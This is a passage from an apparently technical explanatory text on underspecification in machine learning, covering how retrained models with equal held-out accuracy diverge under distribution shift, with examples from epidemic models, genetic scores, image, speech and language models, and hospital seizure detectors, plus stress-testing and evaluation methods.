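Tverskoi, Gothard and Rempala (2026) point out in *Approximating Peak Prevalence in Multistage SIR Epidemics* that this simple result assumes that the population mixes evenly and that a person's chance of recovery doesn't depend on how long they have been ill. A real epidemic would therefore have a different peak, but a more realistic model has more unknowns, and early case counts would hardly determine those any better.

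When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data by gradient descent, which improves the parameters in small steps, the forecast depended on the parameters' starting values. Averaging many such forecasts may not help much. In simulations of hospital admissions, *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1* found that once exponential growth was under way, the mean and median forecasts from fitted models generally overestimated the peak.

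A different kind of data does help. If doctors follow some patients and find that they stay infectious for five days, then β must be 0.3, which rules out the long-infection model. More of the same data may never be enough. *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting* considers a disease for which nobody knows the transmission rate, the share of cases that doctors report or the share of people who were immune at the start. Several combinations of these values, with different values of R₀, produce exactly the same curve of reported cases. Adding a sample survey of either immunity or current infections makes it possible to work out all three.

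### A shift aimed at one model

It would be natural to blame the epidemic example on a lack of data from the later stages. D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a case in which the only difference between two models is a random draw. A random-feature model is a simple neural network,

f(x) = θ₁σ(w₁·x) + … + θ_Nσ(w_N·x),

in which a program draws the vectors w₁, …, w_N at random and never changes them. The function σ is a fixed one, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts only the weights θ. If there are more weights than training examples, many choices of θ fit the data perfectly.

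D'Amour and colleagues compared two models, A and B, that learned from the same examples but had different random vectors. Both models had the same error on ordinary test data. The researchers then shifted every test input by the same fixed amount, in the direction that would harm model A most. Model A's error was then about three times that of model B, which the shift had not been chosen to harm.

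Nobody will shift a hospital's data on purpose to defeat a particular detector, so the threefold figure is closer to a worst case than a forecast. The result still rules out some explanations for model A's weakness. Both models had the same training data, architecture and ordinary test error, so the weakness must come from A's random vectors. Model B will be weak to shifts in a different direction, and neither model's held-out score helps identify the direction it is weak to.

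### A thousand genetic risk scores

Training can also leave behaviour undetermined in a very simple model fitted to real data. A polygenic risk score adds up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Variants that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so within one population a score can often use either of two neighbouring variants and predict equally well. In people of different ancestry, the two variants may not occur together, and then the score's accuracy depends on which one it uses.

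D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic scores to predict the fluid pressure inside the eye. For each score, they picked one variant at random from every group of closely linked variants and fitted a linear model to data from British participants in UK Biobank. They then tested all the scores on other British participants and on people whom the dataset classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.070 to 0.20), where 1 would mean that both tests ranked the scores in the same order and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated. The best score on the British test was therefore a very poor guide to which score to use for other people.

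A low correlation alone does not prove there is a problem. If all 1,000 scores were equally good everywhere, their order on each test would be noise and the correlation would be about zero. The result is worrying because the scores did differ outside the British group. D'Amour and Heller report that underspecification affected how well the scores carried over to other populations.

### Do identically trained models fail alike?

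The skin-cancer network that relied on surgical ink had a different problem, a structural mismatch. Any pipeline that worked well on those photographs would produce a network that used ink. When a pipeline is underspecified, only some of the models that perform equally well on its data are right for the application.

A supplier can find out which problem it has by training the detector several times with different random seeds and comparing the failures. Suppose five detectors each score 95% on the held-out test. If their accuracies on recordings from children are 67%, 68%, 68%, 69% and 67%, something in the data or the task is probably causing all five to do badly. Training with another seed would not help, and the supplier needs different data or a different task. If the accuracies are 67%, 91%, 78%, 88% and 72%, training has left this behaviour undetermined, and the supplier could add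 a requirement about children and keep a detector that meets it. A pipeline can also have both problems, in which case all the detectors do badly and some do much worse than others.

Failures that vary between seeds are good evidence of underspecification, but uniform failures are weaker evidence of a structural mismatch, because changing the seed samples only part of F\*. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, note that different starting weights don't always produce significantly different models. All five detectors might rely on muscle activity because their architecture makes it easier to learn, even though an equally accurate detector could use the discharges.

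*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much disagreement between models a narrow search can miss. The researchers created a dataset in which half the points had random labels, so equally accurate models should disagree about those points. But when they trained 10,000 decision trees on one fixed dataset, varying only the seed and settings such as tree depth, the trees mostly agreed even there. Training 200 trees, each on a different random resample of the data, revealed most of the disagreement.

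### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians knew about equally good models long before D'Amour and colleagues wrote about them. In 2001 Leo Breiman named the phenomenon the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. The *Rashomon set* contains every model of a given type whose accuracy is within ε of the best one, so it is nearly the same as F\*. *Predictive multiplicity* means that models in this set give different predictions for the same case.

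Teney and colleagues distinguish underspecification from Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity. Research on those two topics normally looks at cases from the training distribution, where the concern is that a person's result depends on an arbitrary choice of model. Underspecification, as D'Amour and colleagues use the term, is mainly about how models behave outside that distribution.

Frohnapfel and colleagues measure the disagreement about a single case x with a *conflict ratio*. If n₁ models in the set predict "seizure" and n₀ predict "non-seizure",

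c(x) = min(n₁, n₀)/(n₁ + n₀).

The conflict ratio is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. If seven of ten detectors label a window as seizure, the ratio is 0.3. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the right label, which makes it attractive for a ward. But the result depends on ε, which Frohnapfel and colleagues set to 0.1 in their experiments. If the best model is right 78% of the time, that setting includes models that are right 68% of the time, and few hospitals would consider them as good as the best one.

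A low conflict ratio also doesn't prove that the answer is right, since all the detectors may share the same fault. They may also agree for different reasons. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 neural networks on each of five financial datasets and varied only the starting weights. Explanations of which inputs had driven a prediction could be inconsistent, even contradictory, between networks of similar accuracy. The brain detector and the muscle detector are an extreme case of agreement for different reasons, with a conflict ratio of 0 on every training window.

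### When the ward matches the training data

If the ward's recordings follow the training distribution exactly, much of the danger goes away, because a held-out score from a large enough test then also holds on the ward, whichever member of F\* the supplier shipped.

Matching data also limit how far two detectors can disagree. With yes-or-no labels, they can disagree about a window only if one of them is wrong. Two detectors that are each wrong 5% of the time therefore disagree on at most 10% of windows. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, extend this to any number K of models. If L is their average error rate and KL is a whole number, then the share of cases on which two randomly chosen models agree is at least

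1 − 2K L(1 − L)/(K − 1).

(The bound is very slightly higher when KL isn't a whole number.) On data from a different source, the models' error rates may be quite different, and two detectors that each scored 95% in training could disagree about every window.

Models often agree much more than the bound guarantees. Singh and Castillo trained 78 models to predict whether people released from prison in Catalonia would return. If each model is wrong 35% of the time, roughly the error rate of similar models in their tests, the bound guarantees only 54% agreement between two randomly chosen models. The actual figure was 91%, and all 78 models gave the same prediction for almost 70% of people. Most disagreements were about people close to the cutoff between the two predictions. One likely reason for the high agreement is that the researchers had imposed extra requirements, for example that progress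 in rehabilitation must never raise a person's risk score, which left fewer models to choose from. Earlier studies without such requirements often found more disagreement.

The 78 models made these similar predictions despite giving quite different weights to education, age at first offence and the other inputs. The similarity is reassuring only for prisoners like those in the data. If two inputs usually go together in Catalonia but not in another country, models that weight them differently could make different predictions there, although Singh and Castillo didn't test this.

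In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same neural network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. Nearly all the apparent differences in quality were luck with particular test photographs, so training many networks and keeping the best would have gained little. Jordan showed this by splitting the test photographs into two halves. The networks in the top quarter on one half were on average only 0.02 points better than the rest on the other half. He estimates that the variance in true accuracy was about a twentieth of the variance in test scores.

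The same luck appears in results from Frohnapfel and colleagues' artificial data. Half the labels are coin tosses, so no model's true accuracy can exceed about 75%, but their best tree scored 78.2% on 2,000 test points. Among 10,000 models with a true accuracy of 75%, one would expect the best to score about that high by chance.

Average accuracy hardly changed between Jordan's runs, but individual predictions did. One photograph was classified correctly in 36% of runs and another in 61%. For a patient whose EEG is as ambiguous as those photographs, the diagnosis may depend on the supplier's random seed even if the ward's data match the training data perfectly. Published genetic scores for coronary artery disease raise the same concern. According to Penn Medicine's *Study highlights inconsistencies of genetic markers for predicting heart disease* (2024), the scores varied significantly, which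 may limit their reliability for individual patients.

Models with the same average accuracy can also perform differently for different groups of patients. A detector that is right on 95% of recordings from both adults and children has the same average as the earlier detector, which was right on only 68% of recordings from children. In this case, the supplier can find the difference by scoring the children's held-out recordings separately. This check matters because *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes earlier research showing that disagreement between models disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

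Frohnapfel and colleagues want suppliers to give customers a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for each new case, so that a doctor can look more closely at the disputed ones. They argue that this would help suppliers comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires documentation of a high-risk system's accuracy for "specific persons". The legal argument is debatable because the Act's phrase continues "or groups of persons", so a regulator might accept separate figures for adults and children. The tool is a sensible idea either way, at least for a supplier that has the resources to train and run several detectors.

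### Why a held-out score cannot choose for another setting

Jordan's reassuring findings apply only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. When the distributions differed, he found that retrained networks varied substantially in true accuracy. Teney and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions, we can't tell from the held-out score which of these networks to prefer.

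Suppose two detectors give the same answer on every recording the training distribution can produce, but opposite answers on the ward's recordings. Any score calculated from the training distribution is identical for both, however large the test set and whatever the measure of accuracy. If one detector is correct on 90% of the ward's windows, the other is correct on 10%, and a rule that uses only the held-out scores cannot identify the better one.

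Some earlier papers had recommended choosing models for new settings by their held-out scores. This may often work, since a network that has barely learned to recognise seizures will probably do badly everywhere. But it depends on the model and the shift, so the hospital would need evidence that it works for its own model and the shift it faces. Held-out scores are also least useful for choosing among models that score about the same, as the genetic scores did.

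Teney and colleagues use the term "underspecification gap" for the difference between the information a dataset provides and the information needed to do the task as intended. In many collections of photographs, birds appear in front of trees and cars in front of buildings, so a model could label the pictures from either the object or the background. People know that "bird" refers to the animal, but the labels fit both readings equally well. A general rule such as "prefer shape to texture" doesn't close the gap, because it makes sense to prefer colour or texture for traffic signs and some medical images.

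Teney and colleagues' formal measure of underspecification is less convincing than their argument. It is the largest share of all possible models that could be accurate in training while any two of them disagree on nearly every new input. With yes-or-no answers, two of any three models must agree about each input, so no more than two models could meet this condition. In practice, the researchers use a looser measure. They train several models at once, with one penalty that pushes each to respond to different features of the input and another that discourages responses to meaningless changes, such as variations in isolated pixels. The more models they can train this way without losing accuracy, the more the data leave undetermined. On questions about photographs, they obtained three models that gave identical answers to most of the training and validation questions while relying on different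 parts of the picture.

Some of the models found in this way did better in new settings than a model trained normally. To pick them out, Teney and colleagues need information from outside the training distribution, such as labelled examples from a different setting or an expert who knows which features ought to matter. Training data from several distinct sources can also help. If some hospitals had recorded seizures without convulsions, the muscle detector would have failed on their recordings during training.

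## Retrain and stress-test to find undetermined behaviour

A supplier can test its seizure detector using D'Amour and colleagues' protocol for comparing retrained models. The supplier trains the detector several times, changing only the random seed. It checks that the detectors have nearly equal held-out scores and sets aside any that score clearly worse, because the ordinary test would have caught those anyway. It then puts each remaining detector through stress tests, each of which measures one behaviour the hospital needs, such as accuracy on children.

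If the stress-test scores differ, D'Amour and colleagues compare their spread with that of the held-out scores, or with a familiar difference such as the gap between two rival designs. They use a rank correlation to check whether the held-out score predicts the stress-test score. If the detector with the best held-out score is also the best on children, the supplier can choose by held-out score. The researchers also check whether the differences are systematic or due to chance in a few recordings. For a subgroup, a program can shuffle the label "child" among all the test recordings thousands of times and count how often a random group of the same size produces as much spread between detectors as the actual children's recordings do.

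A few runs can miss a failure. If one run in three yields a detector that fails on children, five runs have an 87% chance of producing at least one. If it's one run in ten, the chance is only 41%. A few runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. With six runs and normally distributed scores, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the measured one. Because changing the seed produces only some of the models a pipeline could return, D'Amour and colleagues treat the spread they find as an underestimate.

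### Three kinds of stress test

A *stratified* test divides the held-out data by some feature, such as age or ward, and scores the model on each group separately. It needs no new recordings, but it can only cover groups already in the data, and small groups give noisy scores.

A *shifted* test uses data that differ from the training data in a specific way. The supplier can collect recordings from an amplifier that the training hospitals never used, or alter the held-out recordings, for instance by adding muscle activity without changing the labels. The result is again an average, which can hide changes that cancel out. If the added muscle activity makes the detector miss 20 more seizures but raise 20 fewer false alarms, its accuracy stays the same.

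A *contrastive* test would reveal those 40 changes, because it compares the detector's outputs on matched versions of the same recording. Swapping the left and right electrodes in the data doesn't change whether the recording shows a seizure, so the detector's answer should stay the same. The supplier only needs to know that both versions should get the same answer, not which answer is right.

### Image, language and health-record models

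D'Amour and colleagues applied the protocol to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 network with different seeds. They also repeated the final training stage 30 times for BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection. The table gives the average accuracy on ordinary and altered photographs, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

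| Test photographs | 50 ResNet-50 networks | 30 BiT networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Pixelation increased the spread between the ResNet-50 networks more than twentyfold, and a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on the altered ones. However, these alterations were at their most severe setting, and few people would use a network that is right one time in five. ObjectNet is a fairer test because it contains unaltered photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The spread there was much smaller, but a spread this wide would still have been very unlikely if errors had fallen at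 random among the networks (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50). The spread on ordinary photographs was consistent with chance (p = 0.203).

The medical results are closer to the hospital's situation. D'Amour and colleagues produced ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina by repeating the final stage of training. The AUC varied more between versions on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. The new camera's sample had only 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test indicated that the smaller sample did not explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two versions gave about equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities differed markedly on the new one.

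The evidence is weaker for ten versions of a network that classifies skin conditions. The researchers checked four skin types and found more variation than expected in one (p = 0.03). With four checks, chance alone would produce a result like that about one time in nine, and the researchers call the finding exploratory.

For text, researchers trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and then ran a second training stage 20 times on each copy, which gave 100 models that score how similar two sentences are. The models' scores were consistently close to human scores, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. The stress test measured how much the similarity score for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" changed when "woman" was replaced with "man", and did the same for many other professions. The correlation between this change and the share of women in each profession was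 0.7 in some models and 0.3 in others. A model's accuracy was only weakly related to how much it relied on gender (rank correlation 0.21), so the task did not require the stereotype. The random seed used in the first training stage also affected the results, so a supplier who repeats only the second stage will probably underestimate how much the models vary.

The health-record study used a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from the records of 703,782 US patients. Doctors diagnose this injury from a blood test that most patients have in the morning, as part of a routine set. They order extra tests at other hours for patients they are worried about. A model can therefore learn from the patient's blood or from the staff's testing habits, which may differ in another hospital. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three network designs.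 They then moved every patient's records to a different time of day and removed the blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the versions differed more from one another. In two versions that differed only in seed, the decisions that changed were mostly for different patients and times.

### A speech recogniser trained with six seeds

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted Granite-Speech-2B, a released speech recogniser, using 460 hours of clearly recorded English from the LibriSpeech collection. They measured its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Every training run started from the same weights, so the random seed could affect only the order of the recordings and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

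Across six seeds, the word error rate varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The seed with the best score on LibriSpeech had the worst on Common Voice. Error rates varied more on Common Voice partly because it is harder, so Ginjala and colleagues also divided each standard deviation by the average error rate. This gave 1.1% for the easier LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% for a harder LibriSpeech set and 18.6% for Common Voice. The change of source therefore explains most of the increase in variation.

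Their main interest was fairness between groups of speakers. They measured it with a normalised gap, which is the highest error rate of any group minus the lowest, divided by the overall rate. To judge whether the seed's effect on this gap was large, they needed something to compare it with, and chose the degree to which the recogniser compresses the audio before its language model receives it. They trained nine versions, one for each combination of three compression settings and three seeds. If g is the average gap over all nine and g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the averages for the three seeds, the variation due to the seed is

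3[(g₁ − g)² + (g₂ − g)² + (g₃ − g)²].

Dividing this by the sum of the nine squared deviations from g gives the seed's share. For ethnic groups in the Fair-Speech dataset, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation and compression for 8.3%. When the researchers shuffled the seed labels 10,000 times, 0.9% of the shuffles gave a result this strong.

They had chosen this as their main measure before seeing any results, and results on the others were mixed. The seed's share was larger than compression's in five of the seven combinations of group and measure they list, but compression accounted for 87.5% of the variation between men and women and 90.8% between age groups. The seed therefore matters more than compression, a major design choice, for only some groups.

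When Ginjala and colleagues turned off dropout, 78% of the spread in the ethnicity gap remained, which suggests that the order of the recordings matters most. They didn't control every source of rounding differences, so they don't name recording order as the only cause. A version of the recogniser with a language model four times as large showed the same pattern over three seeds, with a range of 0.06 points on held-out speech and 2.66 on Common Voice.

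Training on 960 hours of more varied speech weakened the effect. The seed outweighed compression in only 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23, and the two were almost level for the ethnicity gap. More data alone does not seem to be enough, because increasing the training data from 100 to 460 hours of similar recordings had widened the spread by a factor of 1.37. Training on the same 460 hours three times instead of once also widened it.

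The study covers one family of recognisers, in English, with a single run for each of the nine combinations. Ginjala and colleagues consider their estimates of how many seeds a researcher needs accurate only to an order of magnitude. The ethnicity gap had a standard deviation of 0.108 across seeds, so two single runs of the same system will differ in this gap by less than 1.96 × √2 × 0.108 = 0.30 about 95% of the time. A difference smaller than 0.30 between two recognisers, each trained once, is therefore no evidence that one design is fairer.

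### Language models and behaviour that nobody rewards

The same problem affects how language models report their own mistakes. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small model was given arithmetic puzzles. The model was first trained to report when its answer had failed, and then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions and ignored whether it reported failures. Across 20 runs with different seeds, the models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they reported ranged from 26% to 90%. This is a looser case than the speech study because the solving rates aren't equal, but the reporting rate still varied 3.9 times as much as the solving rate.

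Models trained with the same seed can still behave differently. Feng and colleagues split each training batch into smaller portions in six different ways, which leaves the mathematics of training unchanged and affects only how the computer rounds its sums. Admission rates ranged from 19% to 85%. Repeating a run with exactly the same settings gave identical results every time, so a supplier can reproduce a model this way, but its behaviour is still arbitrary.

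In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on example answers that sometimes began with "Thanks for the question", with nothing in the prompt to indicate when. After reinforcement learning, the phrase appeared in 0% to 90% of answers, depending on the run. When they added one of two markers to each prompt and taught the models to use the phrase after only one of them, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly after reinforcement learning. The phrase was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how firmly training specified when to use it.

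Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a similar contrast when they trained models to reason in Greek. Three runs of one configuration scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions, yet all three reasoned in Greek, as their training examples did. The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change the researchers had made to the data or method, and they had already spent weeks building five more datasets to improve the score. They calculate that detecting a true difference Δ between two methods takes about

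n = 2(3.24σ/Δ)²

runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and 3.24 corresponds to a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detection. With σ = 4.4 points, this means about 11 runs per method for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and 40 for an effect of 3.2. They could afford neither, and their value of σ comes from only three runs.

Retrained copies of a model agree somewhat more when the model is larger. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained identically except for their random seeds. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The models converged most on frequent words and grammatical words like "the". On rare words, they disagreed more at the end of training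 than before it began. The largest model had only 410 million parameters, so the result may not hold for today's much larger models. Still, it suggests that a supplier should look for undetermined behaviour first in cases that were rare in training.

### When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

There is strong evidence that held-out scores can still help predict performance in a new setting. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks. For many shifts, the models fell close to a straight line when ordinary accuracy was plotted against accuracy on the shifted data, with both axes stretched near 0% and 100%. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected set of photographs, and 98.4% for models tested on satellite images from later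 years. Adjusting a model's size, settings or training time changed both accuracies together and rarely moved the model off the line.

They also offer a theory of when to expect a line. Suppose each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points, and that the shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. With many features, a linear classifier's accuracy on the shifted data is then approximately

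Φ((α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy drops to about 87.5% and one with 90% to about 81.5%, so the better one stays ahead. The line can disappear if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. When Miller and colleagues added noise to photographs, the line explained 44% of the variation, but it explained 93% when they gave the noise the same statistical shape as the photographs themselves.

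These results are compatible with wide differences between seeds, because a line fitted to models of very different quality is little help in predicting differences between models of equal quality. For example, a set of models might have ordinary accuracies spread evenly from 50% to 95%. If each extra point of ordinary accuracy adds one point under the shift, with random scatter that has a standard deviation of one point, the line explains 99.4% of the variation in accuracy under the shift. Retrained copies of one model might have ordinary accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. With the same line and scatter, ordinary accuracy would explain 1% of the variation between those copies under the shift.

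The most relevant exception for a hospital is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to train and test models that detect breast cancer. Miller and colleagues tested models on images from a hospital that was absent from training and that stained and photographed its samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Artificially varying the training images reduced this spread but did not eliminate it.

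Later papers found other conditions that break the pattern. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models learned to recognise coloured digits when colour was a misleading clue. The pattern held with clean labels but broke down when some labels were wrong and the models had memorised them. Wrong labels and misleading clues are both plausible in EEG, where experts disagree about labels and a drug's effect can give away the diagnosis. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found a curve instead of a line when models relied on misleading clues. This also affects a method that estimates accuracy in a new setting without labels, using how often pairs of models agree. With misleading clues, models agreed more often than the accuracy pattern would suggest, so a hospital using the method could overestimate a model's accuracy. Accuracy may also be a poor measure for such plots if one class is rare, so *Data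 Curation Matters* (2025) plots a score that gives every class equal weight.

### How much of the spread is luck with the test set

Jordan's finding that most variation between ordinary training runs is luck with particular test examples raises another doubt. Perhaps stress tests, which are often small, measure mainly this luck. He derived a formula that helps to check. For a yes-or-no task with n independent test examples, and networks with an average error rate e that are all equally good, the variance of their test scores is about

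e/(2n).

Suppose the supplier tests its detectors on 200 windows from children and they are wrong on 20% of them. The formula gives a standard deviation of √(0.2/400), or 2.2 percentage points, so a spread of two points between detectors would not be a concern, but ten would be. Windows from the same patient are not independent, so the expected spread is larger. The formula also assumes that if 30% of the retrained networks call a window a seizure, about 30% of such windows really are seizures. This was approximately true on ordinary test data but may be false after a shift.

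Luck doesn't explain the main results above. In the speech study, Ginjala and colleagues enlarged one of their test sets from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The uncertainty due to the choice of recordings shrank ninefold, but the standard deviation between seeds hardly changed, from 1.27 to 1.22. After removing the effect of luck, Jordan estimated that the true spread of 1,000 ImageNet networks was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects. He also found one case of large true differences without any shift. When he fine-tuned the larger version of BERT to recognise paraphrases, the true standard deviation was 2.08 points, ten times that of the smaller version, so in that case it does make sense to train several times and keep the best model.

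Differences between seeds also weaken claims that one method is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add them to the usual uncertainty about a comparison between methods A and B:

SE² = SE_test² + δ_A² + δ_B²,

where SE_test comes from the limited test set and δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations between seeds. A larger test set reduces only the first term. If both δs are one percentage point, roughly the middle of the values they found for medical images, the remaining uncertainty is 1.4 points even with unlimited test data. A method that leads by one point would then really be the worse one about 24% of the time. In their simulations, researchers needed a lead of more than three points to be confident. Their estimates of δ come from datasets of a few hundred patients,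 and they expect smaller values for larger ones.

A hospital choosing between two finished detectors can ignore δ, because their training seeds are already fixed. It needs to know which detector works better, and a large enough test will show that. The extra uncertainty returns if the hospital relies on a published comparison of the two methods, or if a supplier retrains its detector for the next release.

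### Add the missing requirement to training

A supplier that finds a wide spread can add the missing requirement to the training. In the two-number detector from the previous section, the data gave only one equation, a + b = 1, for two unknowns. Requiring that extra muscle activity not change the score makes b = 0, so a = 1. For a real network, the supplier could train on pairs of recordings, with and without added muscle activity, and penalise any difference between the two outputs.

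Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tested this approach on a model that predicts whether a patient will be alive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer, using data on 85,432 patients. With all other inputs unchanged, a model trained in the usual way predicted better survival for some higher cancer stages than for lower ones, which no doctor would expect. It did this even at values common in the data.

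Vallon and colleagues asked five clinicians how each factor should affect survival. For nine factors, including age, tumour stage and the level of a protein called PSA, the rule was that a higher value must never raise the predicted chance of survival. The researchers built these rules into the training of a second model. Both models had an AUC of 0.77. The model with the rules did better when trained on only 100 or 200 patients, and the two did equally well with larger training sets. Their predictions for individual patients still differed, so the rules had changed the model's behaviour without making it less accurate. However, all the test patients came from the same database as the training patients, so the study doesn't show that the rules help at a new hospital. The rules could also be wrong, since they depended on the judgement of a few people.

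D'Amour and colleagues expect constraints to have little effect on accuracy when a pipeline is underspecified, since the pipeline may be able to produce an equally accurate model that satisfies them. In a preliminary test, they removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs, and it predicted as well as before. If a constraint greatly reduces accuracy, the problem may instead be a structural mismatch. For example, a skin-cancer network that has to ignore surgical ink will score worse on photographs in which the ink reveals the doctor's opinion.

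How much a constraint reduces performance also depends on how precisely it targets the behaviour. Feng and colleagues added a penalty that kept their language models close to their starting point whenever they answered wrongly. The models then admitted failure much more consistently between runs, but the smaller ones solved a smaller share of the puzzles, while larger ones solved slightly more. The penalty discourages every change in how a model responds after a mistake, including changes that might have helped it solve puzzles.

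### Choose or average the retrained models

If the supplier already has several checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model), it can keep the one that does best on the stress tests, but it should confirm the choice on different patients. Suppose ten detectors are equally good and luck with the 200 children's windows gives their scores a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The best scorer will still look about 3.4 points better than average. Choosing a detector on half of the children and measuring it again on the other half removes this false advantage.

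One stress test is not enough to choose a checkpoint. Across D'Amour and colleagues' retrained language models, scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, so a checkpoint that handled negation well might handle spelling mistakes poorly. The supplier should set a minimum score for each behaviour the hospital needs and reject any checkpoint that misses any of them.

Averaging the outputs of several models, another common remedy, makes results more repeatable. In the studies that Sanchez and colleagues collected, it reduced the standard deviation between seeds from 0.024 to 0.005 for a model that detects cancer in lymph nodes, and from 0.017 to 0.006 for one that outlines the prostate.

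But averaged detectors can still make the same mistake every time. Suppose seven of ten detectors rely on muscle activity and three on the brain's discharges. When a child has a seizure without moving, the average score is 0.3, below the alarm threshold of 0.5, and the combined detector misses it. If the numbers were reversed, the score would be 0.7 and the alarm would sound. D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging is not guaranteed to beat a careful choice of one model. Averaging only the models that pass the stress tests avoids most of this danger.

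### If there is only one finished model

A hospital usually receives a single model file and can't retrain it, so it can't measure how much results vary between seeds. It can still judge the detector it has by running the stress tests on it. If that detector works well on children, it doesn't matter for them that another seed would have produced a worse one.

Results for other copies are weaker evidence. D'Amour and colleagues regard a stress-test result as applying to one checkpoint, not to its design or training method. A published study of "the same" detector may have used a copy trained with a different seed. The hospital should ask the supplier which file the study tested, how many times the supplier trained the detector, how it chose the copy it sells and how much the copies' results on children differed. The hospital should also rerun its stress tests after every update that involved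 retraining, even if the supplier reports an unchanged held-out score.

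## Test the model on labelled data from the place of use

Stress tests cover only the problems people have anticipated. A hospital that wants to know how well a detector works on its patients has to run the detector on their recordings and compare its alarms with the seizures that neurologists mark. Developers' published scores are a poor substitute, as a 2025 challenge for seizure detectors showed.

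### 28 detectors on one hospital's recordings

Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2025), in *SzCORE as a benchmark*, invited developers to submit finished seizure detectors and ran them on private recordings. They later revised the scores in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (2026), which is the source of the F1 scores below unless noted. The recordings covered 4,360 hours from 65 patients at a Danish epilepsy centre. Three neurophysiologists marked the seizures independently and settled their disagreements by discussion, for a final count of 398. Every detector received the same 19 electrodes with the same reference and sampling rate, so a mismatch in format can't explain the results.

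The scoring rules come from the SzCORE framework, in which Dan and colleagues recommend counting seizures as well as seconds or windows. A doctor wants to know how many seizures a patient had and how many the detector missed. An alarm is a true positive (TP) if it overlaps a marked seizure, however briefly. Because the start and end of a seizure are hard to pin down, the rules extend each one by 30 seconds at the start and 60 at the end. An alarm that overlaps no seizure is a false positive (FP), and a seizure without an alarm is a false negative (FN). Events less than 90 seconds apart count as one, and an event longer than five minutes counts as several. Then

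sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)
precision = TP / (TP + FP)
F1 = 2 × sensitivity × precision / (sensitivity + precision).

Precision is the share of alarms that are true. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is low whenever either is low. If a patient has five seizures and the detector finds four and raises six false alarms, its sensitivity is 80%, its precision 40% and its F1 53%. Specificity is left out because it requires a count of non-seizure events, and a stretch of recording without seizures has no definite number of them.

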